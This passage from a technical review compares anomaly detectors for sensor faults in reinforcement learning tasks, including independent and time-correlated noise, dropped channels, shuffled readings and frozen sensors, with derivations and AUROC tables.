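$\mu(t)$ and $s(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $i_t$ at step $t$ of clean episodes, and $S_t$ is the final anomaly score. Near the start of an episode, the average covers only the steps so far. The correction is imperfect, since ACTI was among the eight detectors that separated the false labels.

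To find out which parts of the method matter, Mittag and colleagues also tested ACTI-Forward, which drops the reverse network and uses only $-\log q_f$ as the score. It keeps the same averaging and the same correction for each time step.

### Design of the six-task comparison

Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per task with different random seeds and discarded none for poor performance. For each policy, they collected 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to estimate the normal score at each time step, 20 to set the alarm thresholds and 20 for the test. As in *OOD-RL-Bench*, every fault began at one third of the maximum episode length.

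The comparison covers 15 detectors and treats each policy as one independent observation. Episodes from the same policy share its behavior and the detectors fitted to it, so treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. The averages weight each tier, fault and task equally.

One of the 15 is DEXTER, a window detector that Nasvytis and colleagues introduced. It computes features for each channel over a recent window, including extremes, autocorrelations and frequency content. It scores them with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separate unusual points from the rest in few splits. Aljaafari and colleagues explain that DEXTER uses 794 features per channel and averages the channels' scores.

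### Results by task and tier

The table gives matched-time AUROC for seven of the detectors, averaged over the four common faults and five tiers. The single forward network is the simple transition detector that scores one network's prediction error.

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
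| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
| Single forward network | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.821 | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| Simple window features | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Lyapunov | 0.656 | 0.594 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.657 | 0.439 | 0.630 |

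The Mahalanobis distance did worst on Acrobot, whose joint-angle channels do not fit the ellipsoid it assumes. On LunarLander, the simple window features beat PEDM, although PEDM did better in *OOD-RL-Bench*. The mix of faults probably explains much of this reversal, because the four common faults include none of the changes in physics, which PEDM detected best.

The detectors differed most on weak faults. At the weakest tier, ACTI averaged 0.923, PEDM 0.827, the single forward network 0.809 and DEXTER 0.780. At the upper tiers, ACTI's lead shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02.

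### Where ACTI's advantage comes from

The reverse network did not help. ACTI-Forward's average AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that could be due to chance. ACTI-Forward also raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward. They suggest that correcting the score for each time step may already remove the difficulty that the reverse network was supposed to cancel.

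Averaging over time raised the AUROC most. At the middle tier, lengthening the average from 1 step to 20 raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but the time to alarm grew from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Correcting for the time step added only 0.009 to the AUROC but made the alarm 16 steps earlier. Using the action added 0.010 to the AUROC over all tiers.

Weak dropout shows why averaging helps. If 77% of LunarLander's faulty steps have no dropped reading, about 59% of transitions contain two intact readings. A transition detector without memory cannot distinguish these from clean transitions, so its AUROC cannot exceed about 0.70. But nearly every stretch of 20 transitions includes a dropped reading.

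PEDM's score was not averaged this way. Its overall deficit of 0.041 almost equals ACTI's gain from averaging at the middle tier, so a smoothed PEDM might come close to ACTI, but Mittag and colleagues did not test one. ACTI would still be faster, since it takes 1.7 microseconds per transition and PEDM takes 222.

In a pilot with one policy and comparisons within the episode, the benefit of using the action appeared to be 0.09, compared with 0.010 in the main study. Drift may explain only part of this difference, because the main study changed both the scoring and the number of policies.

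PEDM raised its alarm after 12.5 steps on average, compared with 272 in *OOD-RL-Bench*. The faults and tasks differ, and PEDM's alarm threshold was much stricter in the earlier benchmark. ACTI took 11.1 steps and DEXTER 46.4.

### What the averages say about sensors

The four common faults are three sensor faults and one actuator fault. Mittag and colleagues average AUROC over all four when reporting it by task or tier, so they give no separate figure for noise or dropout.

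The averages still put a lower bound on the result for each fault. No AUROC can exceed 1, so a detector that averages $A$ over four faults scores at least $1 - 4(1 - A)$ on each. For ACTI on Humanoid, that minimum is 0.952, which is high enough to be informative. On LunarLander, where ACTI averages 0.934, the minimum is only 0.736, so its detection of noise there could be nearly perfect or mediocre.

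## Gaussian noise and noise that is correlated over time

Four of the five benchmarks inject noise. In *OOD-RL-Bench* and again in the six-task study, Mittag and colleagues add it to every channel at every step after the onset:

$$y_{t,i} = x_{t,i} + \sigma s_i\,\varepsilon_{t,i}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t,i} \sim \mathcal N(0, 1).$$

Here $x_{t,i}$ is the true value of channel $i$, $y_{t,i}$ is the reading, $\sigma$ is the severity and $s_i$ is the channel's standard deviation in the clean episode. Each channel gets a new random number at each step, so errors at different steps are independent.

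Because $s_i$ is computed over the whole episode, it measures how much a channel varies, not how precise its sensor is. Suppose the lander's height has a standard deviation of 0.4, mostly because the craft descends. At severity 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and it stays that large after landing, when the height should remain at zero. In CartPole, a better policy holds the pole steadier and so receives less noise at the same severity.

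In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues wrote that this scaling preserves the readings' signs and approximate magnitudes. They corrected the claim in November because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Sign changes are common. If a channel's readings are normally distributed around zero, noise reverses the sign of a fraction $\arctan(\sigma)/\pi$ of them, which is 15% at severity 0.5 and 25% at severity 1. When the sign of CartPole's pole angle is reversed, the pole appears to lean the other way.

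### Why independent noise stands out

The formula and the tasks' physics suggest three signs of noise that a detector could use. These are deductions, not experimental findings.

Noise breaks the smoothness of the readings. Take a channel with a standard deviation of 1 that typically changes by 0.05 from one step to the next, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spread of the readings barely grows, from 1 to 1.005, so a marginal detector has almost nothing to work with. The typical change between successive readings triples:

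$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2} = 0.15.$$

The factor of 2 comes from the two noisy readings in each difference. A window detector that measures successive differences, or a transition detector that predicts the next reading, should therefore respond to far weaker noise than a marginal detector can.

LunarLander's contact flags are always 0 or 1, so a one-line rule that rejects fractions could catch nearly every noisy step without a false alarm. Learned detectors may not learn this rule. If a flag is 1 for half of the clean steps, the Mahalanobis distance rates a reading of 0.5 on that channel as more normal than 0 or 1. It may likewise rate the centre of Acrobot's circle as more normal than the points on the circle.

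Acrobot provides the third sign, the identity $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. If noise $a$ falls on the cosine and $b$ on the sine, the sum becomes

$$1 + 2(a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta) + a^2 + b^2.$$

When both errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the middle term has a standard deviation of 0.10 at every angle, and the squares add only 0.005 on average. The sum therefore differs from 1 by about 0.10, whereas in a clean episode it differs only by rounding error. For a joint that swings evenly through the full circle, noise of this size corresponds to a severity of only 0.07.

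### The LunarLander result

The measurements in *OOD-RL-Bench* agree with the argument about smoothness. The window detector had the best matched-time AUROC on noise, 0.999, and its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 0.000. It raised the alarm an average of 0.1 steps after the noise began, or about two steps in total over 20 episodes. One noisy reading is apparently enough to disturb the successive differences, even when the rest of the window is clean. The Mahalanobis distance was not the best detector for any of the sensor faults, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to respond to displaced readings.

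PEDM was much slower. With its strict alarm threshold, it took at least 115 steps on average to raise an alarm for each of the nine faults, including noise.

The 0.999 figure comes from one policy and 20 episodes with logged noise on all eight channels. Noise on every channel gives a detector more evidence than one bad sensor would. Mittag and colleagues give the noise severity only in a configuration file, so the paper alone does not show how weak a noise the detector can catch.

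### Noise that persists from step to step

Real sensor errors often last longer than one reading. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of dust on a robot's camera lens, which distorts a whole series of images in the same way. A simple model of such an error carries part of the previous error forward:

$$n_t = \varphi\, n_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\;\sigma\,\varepsilon_t.$$

The coefficient $\varphi$ is the correlation between one error and the next. At $\varphi = 0$ the errors are independent, and at $\varphi = 0.95$ the expected error takes about 14 steps to halve. The square root keeps the noise's standard deviation at $\sigma$ for every $\varphi$, so changing $\varphi$ only changes how the errors are correlated over time. From here on, $\sigma$ is measured in units of the channel's clean standard deviation.

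Now take a transition detector on a channel that moves slowly. A good prediction for the next reading is close to the current reading, so the noise contributes $n_{t+1} - n_t$ to the prediction error. The variance of that difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(n_{t+1} - n_t) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\varphi\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\varphi).$$

The change in noise between consecutive readings has variance $2\sigma^2$ for independent noise and $0.1\sigma^2$ for noise with $\varphi = 0.95$. The typical change is therefore $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ times as large with correlated noise, although the readings are just as inaccurate. In the earlier example, with clean changes of 0.05 and noise of 0.1, independent noise triples the prediction error and correlated noise raises it by 18%.

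Persistent errors may also do more harm, because they cancel less over time than independent errors do. At $\varphi = 0.95$, the average error over a long stretch is typically about six times as large as it is with independent errors. A policy that acts on such readings keeps correcting in the same wrong direction.

Predicting further ahead recovers some of the signal. Over $\Delta$ steps the variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\varphi^\Delta)$, so at 20 steps the typical error is back to 0.80 of its size under independent noise. Longer horizons helped Danesh and Fern detect drift for the same reason. But predictions of the machine's own motion also get worse at longer horizons.

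### The autoregressive scenarios

Nasvytis and colleagues built three sets of scenarios around correlated noise. Statisticians call a series that depends on its own past values autoregressive, hence the "AR" in the names:

| Scenario | Where the noise goes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ARTS | the observation is nothing but noise, on one channel | an artificial task without reward |
| ARNO | added to the observation | CartPole, Acrobot, Reacher |
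| ARNS | added to the true state before the simulator computes the next one | CartPole, Reacher |

Reacher is a MuJoCo task in which a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target. ARNO is the sensor fault, and the policy acts on the noisy readings. ARNS changes the physics by disturbing the environment's true state. Acrobot is missing from ARNS because disturbing its state tended to raise the agent's reward, so the noise could not be graded by how much it lowered reward.

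In these scenarios, the sensors are noisy from the start, and the policy trains with independent noise until its reward is stable. At a random step in each test episode, the noise becomes correlated over time but stays the same size. Nasvytis and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors could identify a change in the noise's structure rather than the sudden arrival of noise.

The experiments used two patterns of correlation. In one-step noise, each error depends on the previous error, as in the model above. In two-step noise, each error depends on the error two steps earlier, so the noise consists of two separate series that alternate. The paper's illustrations use a coefficient of 0.95 for both. The noise had three strengths, "light", "medium" and "strong", which lowered the reward of a policy trained with independent noise by about 1%, 25% and 50%.

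The published formulas add a random input of unspecified size at each step. When the noise is correlated, this input must be scaled down, as with the square root above, to keep the overall noise the same size. Without that correction, a coefficient of 0.95 would make the noise about 3.2 times as large, and a detector could respond to the size alone.

### How DEXTER scores a window

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect these changes. It works on each channel separately:

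1. It takes the last 10 readings of the channel.
2. A software library, tsfresh, computes a long list of features from them, such as the number of peaks, the median, autocorrelations at several lags and the strength of different frequencies.
3. An isolation forest, trained on clean windows from that channel, scores the features.
4. DEXTER averages the scores over all channels.

The isolation forest needs no examples of faults. Each tree splits the clean windows into two groups at a random cut-off on a random feature, then splits each group the same way. A new window follows the same cut-offs down the tree. The fewer splits it takes to isolate the window, the higher its anomaly score. The list of features is long because nobody knows in advance which feature a fault will disturb.

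DEXTER+C turns the scores into alarms with a cumulative sum. With $A_t$ for DEXTER's score and $\bar A$ for its average on clean data,

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A),$$

and the alarm threshold for $S_t$ should let 1% of clean episodes trigger an alarm. In the published pseudocode, though, the sum may fall below zero during calibration but not during the test. A sum that cannot go below zero climbs higher, so code that followed the pseudocode exactly would exceed the intended 1%.

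### Results on correlated sensor noise

The table gives AUROC for the ARNO scenarios, with one-step noise first in each cell and two-step noise second. OCD and Chan are changepoint detectors, statistical methods that look for the moment a data stream changes.

| Task and noise | OCD | Chan | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, light | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
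| CartPole, medium | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| CartPole, strong | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Acrobot, light | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Acrobot, medium | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Acrobot, strong | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
| Reacher, light | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
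| Reacher, medium | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.63 |
| Reacher, strong | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.61 |

DEXTER came first in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and PEDM averaged 0.59. The changepoint detectors test for a shift in the average reading, which a change in correlation does not cause. In most cases on Reacher, they raised the alarm near the start of the episode. On ARTS, where there is no machine to model, DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83, while PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50.

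The derivation above partly explains PEDM's scores. Under two-step noise, successive errors are uncorrelated, so a one-step prediction error has the same variance, $2\sigma^2$, before and after the onset. PEDM's scores of 0.50 to 0.51 on Reacher fit this. They also suggest that the noise stayed the same size, because PEDM should have easily detected noise 3.2 times as large. Under one-step noise, the prediction error should change, and PEDM scored 0.81 to 0.87.

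By the same reasoning, however, the error should fall. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a detector whose score drops after the onset is rated as highly as one whose score rises. An ordinary alarm responds only to high scores and would need a lower threshold as well to detect such a drop. But PEDM with a cumulative sum, which should react only to rises, responded to one-step noise on Reacher within about 20 steps. Either the errors rose, or its cumulative sum also counted falls.

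CartPole and Acrobot do not fit the simple calculation either, since PEDM stayed near chance on both under one-step noise. This may be because persistent errors make the policy move the machine differently. Less familiar motion would raise the prediction error and could offset the fall.

Score drift can inflate DEXTER's figures because they come from comparisons within the episode. Taking the larger of the two AUROC values means that drift in either direction can raise them. Drift is unlikely to explain AUROCs of 0.9 and above, but it could account for much of the 0.60 to 0.63 on Reacher's two-step noise.

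The alarm times show a clearer difference on CartPole, where DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps to raise an alarm and PEDM's cumulative version took 79 to 199. On Reacher's two-step noise, DEXTER+C took 72, 197 and 111 steps at the three strengths, with a miss counted as the full episode of about 200 steps.

In ARNS, where the noise disturbs the physics, DEXTER scored 0.73 to 0.88 on CartPole but only 0.51 to 0.70 on Reacher. It also scored lower than PEDM on most of the severe action and physics faults that Nasvytis and colleagues took from Haider and colleagues. With severe noise on CartPole's actions, for example, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER 0.55, while with minor noise PEDM scored 0.66 and DEXTER 0.75. DEXTER's ten-step window is a disadvantage when a severe fault can topple the pole within a few steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

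### Two features instead of 794

DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues proposed in October 2025, keeps DEXTER's window and isolation forests but computes only two features per channel. One is the mean of the last 10 readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

$$d = \sum_{j=1}^{9} (y_t - y_{t-j})^2, \qquad k = 1.5\,\exp(-d/\ell^2),$$

where $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity $k$ falls with distance.

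Aljaafari and colleagues tested it on the CartPole and Reacher scenarios. The table shows the AUROC for ARNO, averaged over the three noise strengths. The last two rows come from versions of DEEDEE with one feature removed.

| Detector | CartPole, one-step | CartPole, two-step | Reacher, one-step | Reacher, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| DEXTER | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
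| DEEDEE | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Similarity only | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Mean only | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Over the 12 ARNO comparisons, DEEDEE averages 0.855 and DEXTER 0.806, and most of the gap comes from two-step noise on Reacher. In ARNS the gap is wider, 0.79 to 0.70. The paper claims that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 ARNO comparisons, but its table shows PEDM ahead on strong one-step noise on Reacher, 0.87 to 0.82. It also counts seven wins for DEEDEE over DEXTER, but one is a tie at 0.93, so the record is six wins, five losses and a tie.

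The figures for the older detectors match those of Nasvytis and colleagues in every cell, so differences of a few hundredths may come from different policies or episodes. Aljaafari and colleagues also tuned $\ell$ on 100 validation episodes but did not say whether these episodes contained faults. If the episodes did, DEEDEE was tuned using information that a detector fitted on clean data would lack.

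The saving in computation is more certain. Training on 45 episodes of 100 steps took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation over time. A calculation for a channel whose true value is constant suggests an answer:

| Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ | Spread of the ten-reading mean | Average of $d$ |
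|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.32\sigma$ | $18\sigma^2$ |
| One-step, coefficient 0.95 | $0.92\sigma$ | $3.9\sigma^2$ |
| Two-step, coefficient 0.95 | $0.68\sigma$ | $11\sigma^2$ |

Independent errors largely cancel within a window, so the mean stays near the true value. Correlated errors have the same sign for many steps, so they shift the mean. They also keep the latest reading close to the earlier ones, which lowers $d$. Both features therefore measure correlation indirectly. Two-step noise changes them less than one-step noise does, and DEEDEE's AUROC was lower for two-step noise in all six ARNO comparisons.

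The same reasoning may explain why using 792 fewer features did no harm. An isolation forest picks features at random, so most of DEXTER's splits probably fall on features that the change in correlation hardly affects.

### Later tests of DEXTER

The six-task study of November 2026 includes DEXTER and DEXTER+C, but it injects only independent noise and leaves out DEEDEE. DEXTER's average AUROC was slightly below PEDM's, so its large lead under correlated noise disappeared on this mix of faults. Adding the cumulative sum (DEXTER+C) lowered the average slightly, to 0.900, and nearly tripled the time to raise the alarm, to 132 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues had reported alarm times only for versions with a cumulative sum, so their tests could not show this delay.

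DEXTER was also too slow for some control loops. Mittag and colleagues found that it took 4 milliseconds per transition on LunarLander, which has 8 channels, and 117 milliseconds on Breakout, which has 128. If the time grows in proportion to the number of channels, DEXTER would need roughly 24 to 41 milliseconds per transition on Humanoid, which has 45 channels. That is longer than a Humanoid step, which lasts 15 milliseconds.

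ACTI uses absolute deviations, so an unusually small prediction error also counts as evidence of a fault, which could matter for correlated noise. On Breakout, Mittag and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.922 with absolute deviations, compared with 0.491 and 0.548 for the two versions that count deviations in only one direction. Those tests used the four common faults, so it is still unknown whether absolute deviations help when noise becomes correlated.

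### Reading a benchmark that uses only independent noise

A detector that scores high on independent noise responds to inconsistencies between successive readings. A one-step transition detector will probably score lower on slower errors of the same size, such as those from a smudged lens. A window detector that tracks averages may do better on slow errors than on fast ones, so the ranking of detectors can depend on how quickly the errors change.

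The scenarios of Nasvytis and colleagues do not settle how large these effects are for a healthy sensor that goes bad, because their sensors are noisy before the fault begins. None of the five benchmarks starts with clean readings and then adds correlated noise. An experimenter could do so by storing the previous error in the injector and repeating the test at several values of $\varphi$ with $\sigma$ fixed. The noise's contribution to a one-step prediction error, relative to independent noise, would then be $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$:

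| $\varphi$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

At $\varphi = 1$ the error never changes after the onset, and the noise has become a constant bias.

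## Dropped channels and frozen readings

A dropped channel outputs a placeholder, usually zero, and a frozen channel repeats an old value. Either value can look ordinary, but unlike a noisy reading, it contains no new information about the current state.

### The dropout injector

Mittag and colleagues drop each channel independently at each step after the onset:

$$y_{t,i} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } 0.8\,\sigma, \\ x_{t,i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

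At severity 0.2, each channel has a 16% chance of reading zero at each step. The probability that all eight LunarLander channels work on a given step is $0.84^8 = 0.25$, so about 75% of steps lose at least one reading. Even at severity 1, a channel reads correctly on about one step in five, so no setting disables a channel permanently.

Some of the dropped readings were already zero. During flight both leg-contact flags are 0, so dropout can alter only the other six channels, and it changes at least one reading on only 65% of steps. Once the lander stands on the pad, both flags are 1 and the other six channels are close to zero, so dropout makes much difference only when it removes a flag, which happens on 29% of steps.

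Steps that dropout leaves unchanged still count as faulty, which limits the AUROC of any detector without memory. At severity 0.2, a marginal detector's expected AUROC in flight is at most about $0.65 + 0.35/2 = 0.82$.

A window detector, which covers several steps, does not have this limit. In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues reported that their window features had a matched-time AUROC of 0.998 on LunarLander dropout, with a false-positive rate of 0.000 at 95% detection. The alarm came after 0.9 steps on average, compared with 0.1 for noise. The longer delay is plausible because noise corrupts all the channels at once, whereas dropout has no effect until it hits a channel that is not already zero. At severity 0.2, the wait for that to happen would average about half a step in flight. As with noise, the paper does not state the severity used.

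### When a zero looks normal

Mittag and colleagues argue that clean data rarely contain exact zeros, so dropped readings, which are set to zero, should fall well outside the range of clean data. LunarLander's leg flags are an exception, since they read zero for the whole flight. On other channels, many clean readings can be close to zero even if none is exactly zero. Most detectors measure how far a reading lies from clean ones, so they may miss a dropped reading there.

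In CartPole, a dropped pole-angle reading can lower the anomaly score. Suppose a good policy keeps the pole within about a degree of upright, and the angle has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree. Ignoring correlations with other channels, a true angle of 0.8 degrees adds 0.64 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while a dropped reading, recorded as zero, adds nothing. The same happens on any channel if the injector writes its zeros after normalisation, when zero represents the channel's mean.

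On other channels, such as Humanoid's torso height, which should stay between 1.0 and 2.0, a range check is enough to detect a zero. In Acrobot, zero is a valid cosine, but a dropped cosine can usually be detected from the sine. The sum of squares becomes $\sin^2\theta$, which equals 1 only if the true cosine was also zero. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) puts the rounding error of this identity at about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ for Acrobot, whose observations are 32-bit numbers. A check with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would be well above that error and would miss a dropped cosine only when the joint was within 0.06 degrees of a right angle.

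### A flickering channel and a dead one

A loose plug and a severed cable both cause lost readings, but in different patterns. The table compares a channel under the benchmark's dropout with one that reads zero from the onset of the fault. A LunarLander episode has up to 334 steps after the onset.

| | Flickering, severity 0.2 | Dead for good |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings at zero | 16% | 100% |
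| Average length of a gap | 1.2 steps | the rest of the episode |
| Switches between true value and zero | about 90 | 1 |
| Trace in a later window | repeated jumps | no movement |

Each time a channel drops to zero or recovers, its reading jumps by the true value at that moment. A flickering channel jumps repeatedly, so a detector that misses the first jump has dozens more chances to catch the fault. A dead channel jumps only once, and after that jump leaves the detector's window, the remaining evidence is that the reading no longer changes or agrees with the other channels. A sensor frozen at zero produces the same evidence.

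The 0.998 for flickering dropout does not apply to a dead channel. Danesh and Fern's sensor shutdown is permanent, and PEDM's lowest AUROCs on it were 0.87 on LunarLander and 0.89 on CartPole. Those are the two tasks in which a good policy brings most channels close to zero, which may be why the fault was harder to detect.

### Choosing a value for a missing reading

Benchmarks usually replace a dropped reading with zero, but the software can also repeat the last good value. A third option is to add a "missing" flag as an extra input, set to 1 when the reading is a placeholder.

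How zero and the last value compare depends on the length of the gap. Take a channel with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between readings $k$ steps apart. The mean squared errors after $k$ missing steps are

$$\text{zero: } s^2, \qquad \text{last value: } 2s^2(1-\rho_k).$$

The last value is the better guess as long as $\rho_k$ exceeds one half. Multiplying the last value by $\rho_k$, so that the guess fades towards the average, is better than either, with an error of $s^2(1-\rho_k^2)$. For a channel whose correlation falls by 5% per step, the errors in units of $s^2$ are:

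| Missing steps | Zero | Last value | Fading value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.99 |

These figures assume the machine moves as it did before. In a live episode, the policy acts on the placeholder, so the machine may move differently.

Replacing a dropped reading with a value closer to the true one gives the policy a better input but makes the fault harder to detect. Filling a one-step gap with the last value leaves an error about a third as large as filling it with zero would (the square root of 0.10), so the jump available for detection is also smaller. Dropout tests that use different placeholders therefore test different faults.

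A flag that marks missing readings makes detection trivial, since an alarm can read it directly. In practice, the software that collects the readings often detects when a message fails to arrive, so a learned detector is useful for the losses that this software does not report. The flag is of little use to a policy trained without it. Including it in the policy's inputs does not help if it was always 0 during training, because the network could not learn what a 1 means.

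*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) is a benchmark of models that estimate one quantity from sensors that measure others. It suggests both randomly removing inputs during training and running a failure detector alongside the deployed model to decide which inputs to remove.

A policy can also perform worse after losing a sensor it never needed. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) set one sensor in MuJoCo locomotion tasks to either zero or a constant 5. Policies trained with SAC, a standard algorithm, got worse quickly under sensor faults. Policies trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it, which suggests that it was not essential for these tasks.

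If a machine moves in a regular cycle, a replacement reading can also be based on the current point in that cycle. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) repair faulty sensor readings on a Go2, a four-legged robot, simulated in MuJoCo. If a sensor normally varies over the stride, they replace its reading with the average healthy reading at the same point of the stride. Otherwise they estimate a constant bias and subtract it. When the faulty sensor was known in advance, these repairs raised successful walks from 259 to 451 out of 640. The faults included offsets, drift and spikes as well as dropped and stuck readings, so the gain cannot be attributed to missing readings alone.

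### Plausible values in the wrong order

The correlation break shuffles a channel's readings in time, so no single reading has an unusual value. In the July test on LunarLander, the window features had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised the alarm on the first faulty step.

The November study tested the same fault on five tasks, with ten policies at five severities. Mittag and colleagues report these AUROCs, averaged over the severities. STI is ACTI without the action as an input.

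| Detector | LunarLander | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| STI | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| PEDM | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.957 | 0.881 |
| Single forward network | 0.898 | 0.909 | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Simple window features | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.836 | 0.787 |
| DEXTER | 0.886 | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.668 |
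| Mahalanobis distance | 0.600 | 0.816 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.898 |

The window features dropped from 0.999 to 0.940 on LunarLander. The weak severities probably account for much of this drop, since the weakest ones shuffle only a single channel. On HalfCheetah the window features reached only 0.794, compared with 0.989 for ACTI and STI.

A calculation suggests why a running body is harder for them. Shuffled readings are almost unrelated to their neighbours, so the difference between two successive readings has variance $2s^2$. In a clean episode it has variance $2s^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours. Shuffling therefore multiplies the typical step-to-step change by

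$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}.$$

Shuffling a slowly changing channel such as the lander's height, where neighbouring readings have a correlation of $\rho = 0.99$, makes the changes between readings 10 times as large. A HalfCheetah joint that swings three times a second completes a swing in fewer than seven steps. Its neighbouring readings have a correlation of about 0.59, so shuffling makes the changes only 1.6 times as large. A transition detector can do better because it predicts the swing and responds when a reading is at the wrong point in it. STI's scores show that the action mattered little here.

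A frozen reading, like a shuffled one, is a real value reported at the wrong time. But shuffling makes a channel jump about, whereas freezing holds it still, so a detector that is good at catching shuffled readings may be poor at catching frozen ones.

### Holding the last value

Neither of the two 2026 studies by Mittag and colleagues tests a frozen sensor, so the claims below about detectors are inferences from how the detectors compute their scores.

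If the fault begins at step $t_0$ and affects the set of channels $F$, the reading is

$$y_{t,i} = x_{t_0-1,\,i} \quad \text{for } i \in F \text{ and } t \ge t_0.$$

The set $F$ can contain one channel, which represents a single failed sensor, or every channel, which represents a whole observation that has stopped updating, as happens when a program crashes and its last message stays in memory.

| Detector | One channel frozen | All channels frozen |
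|---|---|---|
| Marginal | responds if the other channels move to values that rarely accompany the frozen one | score stays at its last clean value |
| Window | one channel's spread falls to zero | every channel's spread falls to zero |
| Transition | error is about the expected movement of that channel | error is the expected movement of the whole body |

A frozen sensor keeps repeating a reading that was recently correct, so a marginal detector such as a range check never flags it. If only one channel freezes, comparing it with the other channels may reveal the fault. In the earlier example of two channels with a correlation of 0.9, if one channel is frozen at 1, the pair of readings has an unremarkable score of 1.05 when the other channel also reads 1, but a conspicuous score of 20 when the other channel reads −1.

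If all channels freeze, the detector keeps receiving the same real observation, so its score stays constant. The matched-time AUROC is then the fraction of later clean scores that fall below that constant score. In steady motion with a random onset, it averages 0.5. In LunarLander, where the onset is always at step 166, the AUROC would compare one moment of the descent with a clean twin that goes on to land. It could be high or low depending on which phase scores higher, and neither result would show that the detector had detected the freeze.

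Checking Acrobot's readings against the identity cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 has the same weakness. A frozen cosine violates the identity once the joint has moved, but if the sine freezes at the same moment, the two readings still satisfy it because they describe a real position.

**Window detectors.** A frozen channel has zero spread, which sounds easy to detect. But spread cannot fall below zero, and this limits its contribution to a distance-based score. Suppose a channel's spread within a window averages 0.5 in clean data, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A freeze adds

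$$\left(\frac{0 - 0.5}{0.3}\right)^2 = 2.8,$$

while a fault that triples the spread to 1.5 adds 11.1, and larger faults add more without limit. With eight channels and three features each, a clean window scores 24 on average with a standard deviation of about 7, if the features are independent and normally distributed. One frozen channel could easily disappear in that variation. Scoring each channel separately would make it easier to find.

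**Transition detectors.** A network that predicts the next observation adds a predicted change $\hat\Delta$ to the current one. When all channels freeze, the next reading equals the current one, so the prediction error is the predicted change itself:

$$z_t = \lVert y_{t+1} - y_t - \hat\Delta(y_t, a_t) \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat\Delta(y_t, a_t) \rVert^2.$$

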